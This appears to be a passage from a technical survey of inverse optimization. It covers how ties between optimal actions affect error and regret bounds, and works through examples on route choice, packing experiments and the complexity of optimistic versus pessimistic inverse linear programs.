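A learner with bounded regret can still take an unbounded number of wrong actions if its mistakes keep getting smaller. This can't happen if the features and the expert's weights are whole numbers, as in many routing and matching problems. The expert's best action is unique, so each wrong action then adds at least 1 to the total regret, and the number of wrong actions can't exceed that total. Whole numbers also guarantee a gap, with Δ at least 1/B. The driver's three kinds of morning have a gap of about 0.33. If travel times varied continuously, however, two routes could come arbitrarily close to a tie under the driver's own weights, and no positive Δ would work for every morning.

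## Contexts that vary continuously: ties with probability zero

When travel times vary continuously, there is no fixed gap between the driver's best route and the others, but there are also no exact ties. The motorway's toll is three euros higher than the bridge's, so with w estimated at 2, the two routes tie only if the motorway is exactly six minutes faster. This has probability zero if the time difference varies continuously.

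Suppose there are finitely many actions. Hold the estimate θ̂ fixed, as we can because a new context is independent of the data. Suppose also that for any two actions a and b the score difference

⟨θ̂, ψ(s, a) − ψ(s, b)⟩

has a continuous distribution, meaning that no single value has positive probability. Each pair of actions then ties with probability zero, and so does at least one of finitely many pairs. The tie error is therefore zero and the two errors are equal under every tie-breaking rule. Proposition 2.1 then bounds the action-level error too, without a margin or a factor such as B²/λ.

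This condition depends on the estimate, which is unknown until the data are in. A stronger condition, which covers every nonzero estimate, is that for each pair of actions, the difference between their features has probability zero of lying in any given hyperplane through the origin. This holds whenever the difference has a density in all d dimensions. Unlike covariance diversity, it is a condition on the contexts and not on the mistakes, so it doesn't get harder to meet as the estimate improves. Checking it also doesn't require knowing what the expert chose.

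### Ties in the data and ties in new contexts

The observed contexts can still contain ties. The lowest weight consistent with the driver's choices equals the lower limit from one observed morning, and two routes tie on that morning. If the limits vary continuously, a new morning has the same limit with probability zero. The estimate then fails only if the new limit is the highest of all T + 1. Each limit is equally likely to be the highest, so the average set-level error is 1/(T + 1), or about 2% after 50 mornings.

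When contexts vary continuously, the estimator thus has a set-level error that shrinks as data accumulate. With three fixed kinds of morning, the same estimator settled at w = 2.2, where the tie error was permanent.

Scenario theory makes a related distinction between *support constraints*, whose removal changes the solution, and *active* constraints, on whose boundary the solution lies. *A Posteriori Probabilistic Bounds of Convex Scenario Programs with Validation Tests* (2019) points out that every support constraint is active, but that a constraint can be active without being a support constraint. The paper excludes, as anomalous, problems in which the solution has a positive probability of lying on the boundary of further constraints. The driver's problem is of this kind because the kinds of morning are fixed. After two mornings with roadworks, both mornings' constraints are active at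 2.2, but removing either one leaves the estimate unchanged.

### What brings ties back

Ties return when individual contexts have positive probability. In the linear programs of Ahmadi and colleagues, optimal corners tie only on the boundaries of cones, which have no volume, so a parameter drawn from a density would almost never produce a tie. But an estimator that minimises J often lands on a boundary set by an observed context, and if that context recurs, so does the tie. Rounding has the same effect. If the driver's travel times come in whole minutes and w is estimated at 2, the tie at a difference of exactly six minutes is no longer rare.

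Ties can also persist in contexts that never recur, if the features vary in too few directions. One case is the square example with only its four corners as actions and s uniform between 0 and 1 instead of being 0 or 1. The expert's score is still a₁ + (2s − 1)·a₂, so the expert chooses (1, −1) when s is below 1/2 and (1, 1) when it is above. The features of these two corners differ by (0, 2, 2s), which is perpendicular to the estimate (1, 0, 0), so the estimate gives both corners the same score for every s. The estimator that fixes θ₁ at 1 and takes the shortest vector therefore still returns (1, 0, 0) for every sample. Its set-level error is zero, but any tie-breaking rule that ignores the context is wrong at least half the time.

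### Contexts on a sphere

Fatemi and colleagues use a problem with continuous contexts to show that the bound in Proposition 2.1 can't be improved in general. The problem appears in the proof of Theorem 3.2 in the November 2026 version and of Theorem 3.1 in the May version.

A context s is a vector of length one in d dimensions, drawn from any density on the sphere of such vectors. An action is a number a between −1 and 1, with features (−2|a| + a, a·s). The first weight is fixed at 1 and the other d weights form a vector v, so the score is

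−2|a| + a + a·⟨v, s⟩.

The expert has v = 0. A positive action then scores −a and a negative one −3|a|, so the expert always chooses 0.

For another parameter, let x = ⟨v, s⟩. A positive action scores a(x − 1) and a negative one −|a|(x + 3), while the action 0 always scores 0. The expert's choice is therefore in the optimal set exactly when

−3 ≤ ⟨v, s⟩ ≤ 1.

Each observation confines v to a strip between two parallel hyperplanes, one at distance 1 from the expert's parameter and the other at distance 3. With at least d observations, their directions span the whole space with probability one, so the strips intersect in a bounded polytope around v = 0.

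Fatemi and colleagues consider estimators that minimise J(θ) = f(⟨c, θ⟩ + b), where f is strictly monotone, c and b are fixed in advance, and ⟨c, θ⟩ is not constant on Θ. Minimising J means going as far as possible in one direction, which leads to a corner of the polytope. With probability one, this corner is unique and exactly d faces meet there. Each face comes from a different observation, because the two sides of one strip are parallel and can't meet.

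Suppose d = 2, the observed contexts are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and J(θ) = −(v₁ + v₂). The constraints are −3 ≤ v₁ ≤ 1 and −3 ≤ v₂ ≤ 1, so the estimate is v = (1, 1). In both observed contexts, x = 1, so all actions from 0 to 1 tie. In a new context, x exceeds 1 whenever s points strictly between the two observed directions, and action 1 is then optimal under the estimate. If contexts are uniform on the circle, the error is 25%, and ties have probability zero. A third observation at (0.6, 0.8) moves the estimate to (1, 0.5) and reduces the error to about 15%.

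### The exact distribution of the error

Since exactly d observations always determine the estimate, Campi and Garatti's binomial bound holds with equality:

P( set-level error of θ̂ > ε ) = Σ (from i = 0 to d − 1) C(T, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)^(T−i).

The earlier argument, which set aside one of T + 1 contexts, gave an upper bound of d/(T + 1) on the mean set-level error. Here, leaving out any of the d contexts that determine the estimate always causes a violation. If the new estimate satisfied the omitted constraint, it would also be the estimate from all T + 1 contexts, and the omitted context would not be one of the d that determine it. The mean set-level error is therefore exactly d/(T + 1).

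For d = 2 and T = 2 the mean error is 2/3. The 25% in the worked case was unusually low, since the formula gives an error of 25% or less only one time in 16. For ten free weights and 300 observations, the mean error is 3.3%, and the error exceeds the earlier bound of 4.7% with probability 10%, exactly the probability the bound allows. Of these figures, only the 25% and 15% in the worked case depend on the density of the contexts on the sphere.

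The argument needs at least two free weights. With only one, the "sphere" consists of the two points −1 and 1, so contexts recur and ties again have positive probability. If J favours large values of v, the estimate is 1 once the context s = 1 has appeared. All actions from 0 to 1 then tie in that context, so the set-level error is zero, but a rule that picks the largest tied action is wrong every time the context recurs.

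### From the set-level error to regret

Like any lower bound on the set-level error, this one also applies to the action-level error without further assumptions. In the sphere problem the two errors are equal because, although there are infinitely many actions, ties occur only when x is exactly 1 or −3, which has probability zero for d ≥ 2.

Every mistake is also costly here. With probability one, a wrong action is either 1 or −1. Under the expert's objective these are worth −1 and −3, against 0 for the right action, so each mistake costs a regret of at least 1. With t − 1 observations in round t, a learner's expected regret in that round is at least d/t once t exceeds d. Adding up the rounds gives

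expected cumulative regret ≥ d·log((T + 1)/(d + 1)).

This bound is Proposition 3.5 in the November version and Proposition 3.3 in the May version. For ten free weights and 300 rounds, it is about 33, compared with the earlier upper bound of 44 on the expected number of mistakes.

The bound grows as d log T, the same rate as the best upper bounds mentioned earlier for contexts chosen by an adversary. Fatemi and colleagues conclude that random contexts are effectively no easier than adversarial ones for the estimators they consider. In the introduction to the May version, they wrote more broadly that worst-case sequences of contexts are typical rather than rare.

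The broader reading doesn't hold, because no lower bound of order d log T can apply to every learner. Sakaue and colleagues note that Gollapudi and colleagues also have a method whose regret stays below a limit that doesn't depend on T, although the limit grows exponentially in d log d. Sakaue and colleagues prove a lower bound of order d that applies to all learners. In each of the first d rounds, their adversary offers actions along a new axis. The best end depends on the sign of a weight, and earlier rounds reveal nothing about that sign. If coin tosses decide the signs, any learner loses on average half the difference in value between the two ends in each of these rounds.

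### Two estimators that make no mistakes on the sphere

The restriction on J excludes the squared length of θ, which Fatemi and colleagues use in their simulations. In the sphere problem, the squared length is 1 + ‖v‖², which is smallest at v = 0, the expert's own parameter. Since v = 0 is consistent with every choice, the shortest-vector estimator has no error, even without data. The normalisation causes this, because fixing the first weight at 1 amounts to an initial guess that happens to be right.

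The incenter doesn't rely on that normalisation, but a short calculation shows that it makes no mistakes here either, after a single observation. With the first weight θ₁ now free, the margin constraints in an observed context are

θ₁ − x ≥ √2 and 3θ₁ + x ≥ √10.

Adding them gives θ₁ ≥ 1.14. The vector with θ₁ = √2 and v = 0 satisfies both constraints in every context, so the shortest feasible vector has a squared length of at most 2. The length of v is therefore at most 0.83. In any new context, x then lies between −0.83 and 0.83, and 0 is the only best action.

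For one problem to be hard for a whole class of estimators, J must be restricted to exclude the squared distance to θ*. The lower bound therefore applies to estimators that select a corner in a direction chosen in advance.

### Lower bounds for every learner

The November version adds a bound without this restriction. Proposition 3.1 covers any method that turns T observations into predictions, whether or not it estimates a parameter. For some constant c and all sufficiently small ε and β, if

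T ≤ c(d + log(1/β))/ε,

then for every learner there are an expert and a distribution of contexts for which the action-level error exceeds ε with probability at least β. The proof uses contexts with two actions, one with features 0 and the other with features s. Predicting the expert then means classifying s by the sign of ⟨θ*, s⟩, and the bound follows from a 1989 theorem by Ehrenfeucht and colleagues. The action-level rate of the incenter is therefore the best possible in the worst case, up to a constant.

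In Proposition 3.1, the hard problem may depend on the learner and on T, so a problem that is hard with 100 observations may be easy with 1,000. In the sphere result, the same problem is hard for every estimator in the restricted class and every T from d upwards. Cumulative regret requires this stronger kind of result because the expert and the distribution stay the same from round to round.

Neither result shows whether continuous contexts allow a faster rate for all learners. Balcan and Long (2012), in *Active and passive learning of linear separators under log-concave distributions*, answer this for the same two-action problem. They assume the contexts have a log-concave distribution, meaning one with a density whose logarithm is concave, such as a Gaussian or a uniform distribution on a convex set. Ties then have probability zero, but they show that for any such distribution that varies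 in all d directions, the choices still reveal too little for any learner to guarantee an error below the order of d/T for every expert. If the distribution also has mean zero and d is at least 4, every consistent estimate achieves this rate, without the log(T/D) factor in the general classification bound.

| Result | Learners covered | What may depend on the learner and T |
|---|---|---|
| Proposition 3.1, November 2026 | All | The expert and the distribution |
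| Balcan and Long | All | Only the expert |
| Sphere problem | Minimisers of a monotone function of a linear one | Nothing |

All three results assume that contexts arrive at random. Balcan and Long also show that if the learner can choose which contexts to ask about, the number of answers it needs grows with the logarithm of 1/ε instead of with 1/ε.

### What the simulations measure

Fatemi and colleagues ran the same simulations in both versions of their paper. There are 15 actions, each represented by a random vector of length one that stays fixed throughout a run. A context is a d × d matrix whose entries are independent and uniform between −3 and 3, and the features of an action are the matrix times the action's vector. The expert's weights add up to one. With d set to 5, 10 and 20, they compared three estimators on up to 300 observations:

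- the shortest consistent vector whose weights add up to one
- the incenter
- the fast approximate algorithm, run for as many steps as there are observations

They measured the action-level error on 1,000 new contexts, broke ties in favour of the action listed first, and averaged over 10 runs.

The error fell roughly in proportion to 1/T for all three estimators and grew with d. The approximate algorithm did about as well as the shortest consistent vector, and the incenter did best in every dimension. Fatemi and colleagues suggest that the margin helps by reducing ties.

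New contexts in this design have ties with probability zero. For two actions with vectors a and b, the score difference is θ̂ᵀs(a − b), a weighted sum of the entries of the matrix s. Each weight is the product of an entry of θ̂ and an entry of a − b. The weights are not all zero, because θ̂ is not zero and the two random vectors differ, so the sum has a continuous distribution and equals zero with probability zero. The same holds for all 105 pairs of actions and each of the three estimators, so the tie-breaking rule doesn't affect the measured error, apart from numerical coincidences. The margin does remove ties in the observed contexts, but the test doesn't use those contexts.

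A more likely explanation is that the incenter lies in the middle of the consistency set, while the shortest vector usually lies on its edge. Suppose there are two weights and two actions, and the feature difference points in a uniformly random direction. The consistent directions then form an arc around the expert's direction, and an estimator's error is proportional to its angle from the expert. For large T, the gaps from the expert's direction to the two ends of the arc are nearly independent and exponentially distributed, and an estimator that takes one end has an average error of about 1/T. The incenter takes the midpoint, so its angle from the expert is half the difference between the gaps, and its average error is about 1/(2T). It therefore makes half as many mistakes, even though neither estimator ever ties in a new context.

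Results are similar when there are many weights. *Generalization error in high-dimensional perceptrons* (Aubin, Krzakala and colleagues, 2020) studies two actions and Gaussian contexts, where ties again have probability zero. When the number of observations per weight, α, is large, the classifier with the largest margin has an error of about 0.50/α. This classifier is nearly the same as the incenter here, because Gaussian vectors with many components have almost equal lengths. The lowest average error any method can achieve is about 0.44/α. By the argument that sets one context aside, an estimator that goes to a corner of the consistency set would have an error of about 1/α, so the factor is again about two.

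The shortest vector in the simulations should also end up at a corner of the consistency set, because the squared length becomes almost linear across the set as it shrinks, unless the expert's weights are all equal. For ten weights that add up to one, nine observations then determine the estimate, and its average error after 300 observations should be close to 9/301, or 3%. The calculations for two actions don't show how much better the incenter should do with 15 actions.

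The comparison also changes the normalisation, since the incenter's weights don't have to add up to one. Another estimator could separate the effect of the margin from that of a central position. For example, the average of all consistent vectors of length one is central but imposes no minimum lead. If it predicted as well as the incenter in new contexts, the improvement would not come from the margin itself.

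## Integer programs: writing uniqueness into the error

The estimators behind Proposition 2.1 and the incenter theorem have no solution if an observed choice isn't optimal under any weights. For example, on an ordinary morning the driver might miss a turn on the way to the bridge and take 34 minutes instead of 32. The direct way over the bridge costs the same and is faster, so it is the better choice whatever w is.

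Kitaoka's *outperformance inverse optimization*, from October 2026, looks for weights whose best action is at least as good as the observed one in every component. It doesn't require the observed choice to be optimal. For the driver, that means a route that takes at most 34 minutes and costs at most €2. The direct way over the bridge meets both conditions, and it is the only best route whenever w is strictly between 2/3 and 5.

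The method is meant for mixed-integer linear programs, which have a linear objective and linear constraints but require some variables to be whole numbers, such as how many copies of an item to pack. Many methods for imperfect choices need the set of available actions to be convex, and requiring whole numbers usually makes it non-convex.

### When a loss of zero is misleading

In this setting an action is a list of numbers x, which are also its features. Larger is better in every component, so minutes and euros again carry a minus sign, and no weight is negative. An action x *outperforms* the observed action x′ if it is at least as large in every component, which includes x′ itself. The new loss is

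loss(θ; x′, s) = max over all available x of ⟨θ, x⟩ − max over available x that outperform x′ of ⟨θ, x⟩.

It is zero exactly when the optimal set contains an action that outperforms x′. The older *suboptimality loss* subtracts the score of x′ itself, so it measures how far the observed action is from optimal.

In the wrong-turn example, suppose the weights on minutes and euros add up to one and w is still their ratio. As long as the bridge is the best route, the old loss is 2/(1 + w), since the driver lost two minutes. It falls as w rises, because minutes then matter less, and reaches its minimum at w = 5, where the back road is as good as the bridge. Minimizing the old loss therefore gives 5 instead of the true weight of 3. The new loss is zero for every w from 2/3 to 5, so 3 and 5 score equally.

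However, the new loss is also zero at w = 5 itself. The bridge and the back road both have a value of 42 at that point, and the bridge outperforms the driver's trip. The solver may still return the back road, which takes 42 minutes.

Ties can make the loss zero for every data set. Suppose a viewer picks two of four films. If all films have the same weight, all six pairs tie, so the optimal set contains whichever pair the viewer picks, but the solver may return any of the six. Kitaoka proves that equal weights give a loss of zero whenever the available actions form an *M♮-convex* set, a class of discrete sets that includes all ways of choosing a fixed number of items.

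### Counting a tie as an error

Kitaoka therefore states the guarantee for a stricter error. In a given context, the error of θ is

- 0 if there is exactly one optimal action and it outperforms x′
- 1 otherwise.

The *error rate* of a weight vector is the probability that it has an error in a fresh context. A weight vector *passes* on the data if it has no error in any observed context. Passing is stricter than having zero loss, because it also rules out ties.

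When the error is 0, the solver can return only one action, and that action outperforms the observed one. The error rate is therefore an upper bound on how often the solver returns an action that falls short, under any tie-breaking rule. A tie in a new context already counts as an error, so no separate step from sets to actions is needed. Ties in the data also count as errors, so the driver's estimate of w = 2.2, which stayed at the value where the motorway and the back road tie, fails as soon as the data include roadworks.

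If the decision-maker is an expert with a unique best action and non-negative weights, only that action outperforms itself. Any other action at least as good in every component would score at least as high under θ*, which contradicts uniqueness. The error rate is then

P( Opt(s, θ̂) ≠ { a*(s) } ),

the same probability that the incenter theorem bounds in the November 2026 version of Fatemi and colleagues' paper. With an imperfect decision-maker, the definition also counts some harmless ties as errors. Two packings may tie and both contain everything the decision-maker packed, in which case either would do.

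Requiring a unique optimum excludes very few weights. Kitaoka (2025), in *Inverse Mixed-Integer Programming*, relies on a lemma that almost every weight vector gives unique optimal features in any finite list of contexts. But the excluded weights may be the only ones that make the observed action optimal. Suppose the available actions are (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1), and the observed action is (1, 1). Only equal weights make (1, 1) optimal, and they make all three actions tie, so no weight vector makes (1, 1) the unique optimum. If the first two actions are (3, 0) and (0, 3) instead, (1, 1) is not optimal under any weights, and the new loss is at least 1/2. Kitaoka uses this second case to show that an action can be suboptimal under all weights even though no other available action is better in every component.

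### A bound for every weight vector that passes

Let κ be the largest number of different actions that the solver can return in one context as the weights vary. Kitaoka's Theorem 6.3 assumes that κ is finite and at least 2, that the available actions are bounded, and that the solver returns corner solutions. With T observations, d weights and T at least d, it states that with probability at least 1 − β every weight vector that passes on the data has

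error rate ≤ (2/T) × ( d log₂(2eTκ²/d) + log₂(2/β) ).

Unlike Proposition 2.1, the theorem holds no matter how the observer found the weights. It doesn't require the decision-maker to be optimal, or even any weights to pass, although it is vacuous if none do.

The proof uses a hypothetical second sample of T contexts. If some passing weight vector has an error rate above ε, then with probability at least 1/2 it makes at least εT/2 errors in the second sample. The chance that such a vector exists is therefore at most twice the chance that some vector makes no errors in the first sample and at least εT/2 in the second.

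We pair each context in the first sample with one in the second and toss a coin for each pair to decide whether to swap them. Since all contexts are drawn independently from the same distribution, swapping doesn't change any probabilities. For a fixed pattern of errors on the 2T contexts, all the errors end up in the second sample only if every coin toss for a pair containing an error comes out the right way. If there are at least εT/2 errors, this has probability at most 2^(−εT/2).

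It remains to count the patterns. Whether θ makes an error in a context depends only on how it ranks the actions the solver can return there, including ties. The weight vectors that tie a given pair of these actions form a hyperplane through the origin, and the 2T contexts produce at most Tκ(κ − 1) such hyperplanes. They divide the weight vectors into cells, and the ranking, and so the error pattern, is the same throughout each cell. The count has to include cells that lie on the hyperplanes, because ties occur there. Kitaoka includes them by replacing each hyperplane with two parallel copies, one on each side, so that the tied vectors get a region of their own. There are at most (2eTκ²/d)^d cells.

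Multiplying the number of patterns by the probability for each, and doubling the result, gives

2 × (2eTκ²/d)^d × 2^(−εT/2).

Setting this equal to β and solving for ε gives the theorem. For ten weights, 1,000 observations, κ = 15 and β = 0.1, there are at most about 2^169 patterns, out of a conceivable 2^2000. A weight vector with an error rate above the bound would typically make at least 173 errors in the second sample, so each pattern has a probability of at most about 2^(−173).

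### What the wider coverage costs

In this example the bound on the error rate is about 0.35, while the simple set-level formula of Fatemi and colleagues gives about 0.025. Lowering the bound to that level would take about 17,500 observations.

The two figures bound different events. The 2.5% limits how often one particular estimate excludes an optimal expert's action, and it allows ties. The 35% limits how often any passing weight vector has a tie or a best action that falls short, even if the decision-maker is imperfect.

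The figure is higher because the bound covers every passing weight vector and because the proof also has to work for imperfect decision-makers. Counting ties alone does not explain the increase, since for an optimal expert the incenter theorem bounds the same event as Theorem 6.3, and its bound is also 2.5%.

The scenario theorem behind the incenter result doesn't apply directly to such decision-makers, because the weights that pass in one context need not form a convex set. For example, suppose the observed action is (1, 1, 1) and the other available actions are (4, 1, 1), (1, 4, 1) and (3, 3, 0). The weights (1, 0, 0) select (4, 1, 1) and the weights (0, 1, 0) select (1, 4, 1). Both of these actions outperform the observed one, so both weight vectors pass. Their midpoint, (1/2, 1/2, 0), selects (3, 3, 0) and fails, because that action's last component is smaller than the observed action's.

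The general bound can also be much looser than a direct argument. For the driver without wrong turns, with two weights, three routes and β = 0.05, Theorem 6.3 gives an uninformative bound of 103% after 50 mornings, and the bound falls to 10% only after about 670. The earlier argument from the two ends of the consistency interval gave 7.1% after 50 mornings for every consistent w. That figure also holds with ties counted as errors, because a passing w lies strictly between the limits seen so far.

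### When the number of solutions grows with the problem

The bound depends on κ only through its logarithm, but in integer programs κ can grow exponentially with d. If every variable is 0 or 1, there are at most 2^d actions. Then log₂ κ² is at most 2d, and multiplying by d gives

error rate ≤ (2/T) × ( d log₂(2eT/d) + 2d² + log₂(2/β) ).

The bound now contains a term of order d²/T. For ten such variables, 1,000 observations and β = 0.1, the bound is about 59%. For 100 variables, it falls below 100% only after about 42,000 observations.

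Kitaoka leaves open whether this dependence on κ is necessary. It isn't necessary for an optimal expert and the incenter, because the theorem for that case holds for any number of actions. A bound for every passing weight vector, or for imperfect decision-makers, might still have to depend on κ.

For fixed κ, the order d/T cannot be improved except for the logarithm. Theorem 6.5 shows this with a version of the sphere problem that keeps only the actions −1, 0 and 1, so κ = 3. To keep all weights non-negative, Kitaoka splits each free weight into a positive and a negative part, which makes d an odd number of at least 5. For β up to 1/2 and enough observations, with probability at least β some passing weight vector has

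error rate > (d − 1 + 2 log(1/β)) / (8T).

The corner of the consistency set that made the original problem hard produces ties in the data, so it does not pass. Moving it slightly towards the expert's parameter removes the ties and leaves the error rate almost unchanged. How far to move it depends on the distribution of contexts, so the result shows that a vector with a high error rate can pass, but not that an ordinary method would return one.

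The bounds in the two theorems are far apart because of their constants. With d = 11, κ = 3, 1,000 observations and β = 0.1, the upper bound is about 27.5% and the lower bound is about 0.18%.

### Packing experiments

Kitaoka compared the two losses on packing problems in which the observed choices were made suboptimal by design. Each problem had between 20 and 100 items, with up to four copies of each, and a limit on total weight. The true item values were random and added up to one. To create each observed packing, Kitaoka computed the best packing under the true values and removed one copy of each packed item with probability 0.2. The best packing under the true values therefore always outperformed the observed one.

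Each run had 20 observed contexts, and there were 50 runs for each number of items. A run succeeded if the method found values for which the solver's packing outperformed the observed packing in all 20 contexts. Every method was limited to 4,000 solver calls. The new loss needs two calls per context at each step, one for the best packing and one for the best packing that outperforms the observed one, so it allowed half as many steps as the old loss.

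Three of the methods ran with either loss:

- The *subgradient method* moves the values away from the packing the solver returns and towards a target. With the old loss the target is the observed packing, and with the new loss it is the best packing that outperforms it.
- The online Newton step is the update that Sakaue and colleagues used for contexts chosen by an adversary.
- *MetaGrad* runs several such updates with different step sizes and combines them.

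A fourth method, which applies only to the new loss, alternates between choosing the best outperforming packings and fitting the values as if the decision-maker had chosen them.

| Items | Subgradient, new / old loss | MetaGrad, new / old loss | Online Newton step, new / old loss | Alternating method, new loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 98% / 16% | 86% / 6% | 34% / 0% | 90% |
| 40 | 96% / 0% | 52% / 0% | 2% / 0% | 88% |
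| 60 | 92% / 0% | 46% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 86% |
| 80 | 90% / 0% | 8% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 82% |
| 100 | 76% / 0% | 12% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 84% |

With the subgradient method, the new loss succeeded in most runs at every size, while the old loss almost never succeeded with more than 20 items. However, the experiment's design favours the new loss, because the decision-maker only ever leaves items out.

Kitaoka also measured the *shortfall*, the number of copies missing from the returned packing compared with the observed one, averaged over contexts. With the online Newton step, the old loss had the smaller shortfall in 148 runs and the new loss in 75, with 27 ties. Kitaoka suggests that the online Newton step did not converge within the limit on solver calls. The new loss also had half as many steps, which may have hurt its results. This was the only one of the 15 comparisons across five kinds of problem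 that the old loss won.

These success rates don't test Theorem 6.3. They come from the same contexts in which the method fitted the values, and the scoring doesn't check whether the packing that the solver returns is the only best one. The theorem would give no useful bound with 20 observations anyway, because it requires at least as many observations as weights, and even with 20 items its bound is far above 100%.

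Ties did affect how Kitaoka designed the alternating method. After the alternating method stops, the subgradient method runs with very small steps, because the solver may still return a packing that falls short even when the loss is zero. When this happens, the difference between the returned packing and the best one that outperforms it is not zero, so that difference can move the values away from the tie. The online method on the square escaped its ties in the same way.

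A small positive loss doesn't guarantee a small shortfall either. In one of the experiments with real data, the decision-makers were researchers choosing which papers to cite, and an action recorded how often the chosen papers covered each word in a list. The method with the lowest median loss, 0.00012, had a median shortfall of 4.3, while another method with a median loss of 0.059 had a shortfall of 3.6. The solver returns the highest-scoring action, and a small loss means only that some outperforming action scores almost as high.

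## Requiring that some optimal action is right, or that every one is

Kitaoka's loss allows ties, while the stricter error in Theorem 6.3 counts them as mistakes. The same choice between a weak and a strict requirement arises in linear programming, without random contexts or probabilities.

Buchheim and Duer (2026), in *On the feasibility of generalized inverse linear programs*, study linear programs in which someone can adjust some of the numbers, such as costs or capacities, within limits. Write p for the adjustable numbers, Opt(p) for the set of optimal solutions and Y for a *target set* of desired solutions. There are two versions of the question:

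- *Optimistic*: is there an allowed p for which at least one optimal solution lies in Y?
- *Pessimistic*: is there an allowed p for which optimal solutions exist and all of them lie in Y?

The terms "optimistic" and "pessimistic" come from bilevel optimization, where a leader chooses p and a follower then solves the program. An optimistic leader assumes the follower will break ties in the leader's favour, and a pessimistic one assumes the opposite. Buchheim and Duer note that work on inverse optimization usually takes the optimistic view.

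Earlier sections used both requirements, with the expert's action as the only target. A set-level miss is a context in which the estimate fails the optimistic requirement, and the incenter theorem bounds the probability of failing the pessimistic one. The action-level error lies between the probabilities of failing the two requirements. It equals the lower probability if every tie goes to the expert's action and the upper one if no tie does.

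### A charge that is just high enough

Suppose a firm must move one load by road, rail or both. The shares sent by road and rail, y₁ and y₂, are non-negative and add up to 1. In thousands of euros, the whole load costs 3 + p by road and 5 by rail, where p is a charge that the government can set anywhere from 0 to 2. The government wants the whole load to go by rail, so its target is (0, 1).

At p = 2, every split costs 5, so the target is among the optimal solutions and the answer to the optimistic question is yes. The answer to the pessimistic question is no, because the firm may still use the road at this charge, and a lower charge would make the road strictly cheaper. If the government could set the charge even slightly above 2, both answers would be yes.

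If the target is an even split, the answers under the two requirements differ no matter how high the charge can go. Only p = 2 makes an even split optimal, and it makes every other split optimal too.

With the higher limit, the pessimistic government also has no lowest charge that works, because every charge above 2 works but 2 itself does not. An optimistic government would choose exactly 2.

### How to certify a unique optimum

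The freight problem is in *standard form*, which means that its constraints are equations and its variables are non-negative. We can prove that a solution is optimal by assigning a price to each equation. A variable's *reduced cost* is its cost minus the value, at those prices, of what it contributes to the equations. A feasible solution is optimal if and only if there are prices at which every reduced cost is non-negative and every positive variable has a reduced cost of zero. The second condition is called *complementary slackness*.

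*Strict* complementary slackness also requires every variable that equals zero to have a positive reduced cost. Buchheim and Duer show that a feasible solution is the only optimal one exactly when it is a corner of the feasible region and some prices satisfy this stricter condition.

The freight problem has one equation, y₁ + y₂ = 1. With the whole load on rail, the price has to be 5, which gives rail a reduced cost of 0 and road a reduced cost of p − 2. Any other split costs (p − 2)y₁ more than the target. This difference is positive when p is above 2 and zero when p equals 2.

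The even split shows why the solution must also be a corner. At p = 2, both variables are positive and both reduced costs are zero, so strict complementary slackness holds, yet every split is optimal.

We can search for a suitable p by maximising a number ε while requiring every variable that is zero in the target solution to have a reduced cost of at least ε. For a given target in standard form, the conditions are linear in p, the prices and ε, so this is another linear program. If the target is a corner, the pessimistic answer is yes exactly when ε can be positive. For the freight target, the largest ε is 0 when the charge can't exceed 2, and 0.5 when it can go up to 2.5.

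The cone test of Ahmadi and colleagues gives the same answer: a decision is the only optimal one exactly when the cost vector lies in the interior of its cone. The cone consists of all non-negative combinations of the *normals*, the coefficient vectors of the constraints that hold with equality at the decision. At (0, 1), the constraint y₁ ≥ 0 has the normal (1, 0). The equation counts as two inequalities, with normals (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Together they generate all cost vectors (c₁, c₂) with c₁ ≥ c₂, and the interior consists of those with c₁ > c₂. The firm's costs are

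(3 + p, 5) = 5 · (1, 1) + (p − 2) · (1, 0),

so the coefficients are the price of the equation and the reduced cost of the road.

The cone also shows a weakness in the field's standard formulation, which seeks the smallest change to the costs that makes a given decision optimal. If the original costs lie outside the cone, the nearest costs in the cone are on its boundary, because from any interior point one could move closer to the original costs. The smallest change therefore always leaves the given decision tied with another.

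A normalisation can also force the cost vector onto the boundary. Ahmadi and colleagues give an example in which the objective is a cost to minimise, the constraints are x₁ ≥ 0 and x₁ ≥ x₂, and the decision is (0, 0). The cone of supporting costs is two-dimensional, but (1, 0) is its only member with non-negative weights that add up to 1. They use the example to show that a normalisation can leave a single parameter. But that parameter is on the boundary and makes every point (0, x₂) with x₂ ≤ 0 optimal.

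### When one solution has several descriptions

Solvers usually represent a corner by a *basis*, a selection of as many variables as there are independent equations. When the other variables are set to zero, the equations determine the selected ones. Buchheim and Duer also consider a target basis instead of a target solution. In the optimistic version, the basis has to give an optimal solution, and in the pessimistic version it has to be the only basis that does.

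If p can change the right-hand sides of the equations, the optimistic question is NP-complete, and no known algorithm answers all such questions in time polynomial in the size of the program. The pessimistic question is *tractable*, meaning that a polynomial-time algorithm exists for it. Buchheim and Duer find this notable because pessimistic problems are more often the harder ones in bilevel optimization.

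The difficulty comes from *degeneracy*. If a selected variable happens to equal zero, another variable can often replace it in the basis without changing the solution. A small program shows the effect: maximise y subject to

y + s = p and y + t = 1 − p,

where all variables are non-negative and p can be anything from 0 to 1. Let the target basis be {s, t}, which sets y to 0. The largest possible y is the smaller of p and 1 − p, so the target is optimal only if p is 0 or 1.

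At p = 0, the variable s equals zero, and the basis {y, t} gives the same solution. The first equation keeps y from rising, so a proof of optimality has to put a nonzero multiplier on that equation. At p = 1, the nonzero multiplier belongs on the second equation instead. The target basis is the same in both cases, so it does not determine which multipliers will work.

Using n copies of this program gives 2ⁿ combinations of zeros and ones. Buchheim and Duer treat each combination as an assignment of "false" and "true" to n logical variables, then add constraints that let the target basis be optimal only if the assignment satisfies a given logical formula. The optimistic question is therefore at least as hard as deciding whether such a formula can be satisfied, which is a standard NP-complete problem.

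In this construction, the answer to the pessimistic question is no for every formula, because every p that makes the target basis optimal also allows a replacement. In general, a basis can be the only optimal one only if every selected variable that another could replace is positive. Complementary slackness then requires those variables to have reduced costs of zero. The target basis therefore determines which constraints must be equalities, so solving a single linear program answers the question.

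| Target | What p can change | Optimistic | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| One solution, standard form | Costs and right-hand sides | Tractable | Tractable |
| One solution, inequalities only | Right-hand sides | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| One solution, inequalities only | Costs | Tractable | Tractable |
| One basis | Right-hand sides | NP-complete | Tractable |
| One basis | Costs | Tractable | Tractable |
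| One variable equal to zero | Either | NP-complete | NP-complete |

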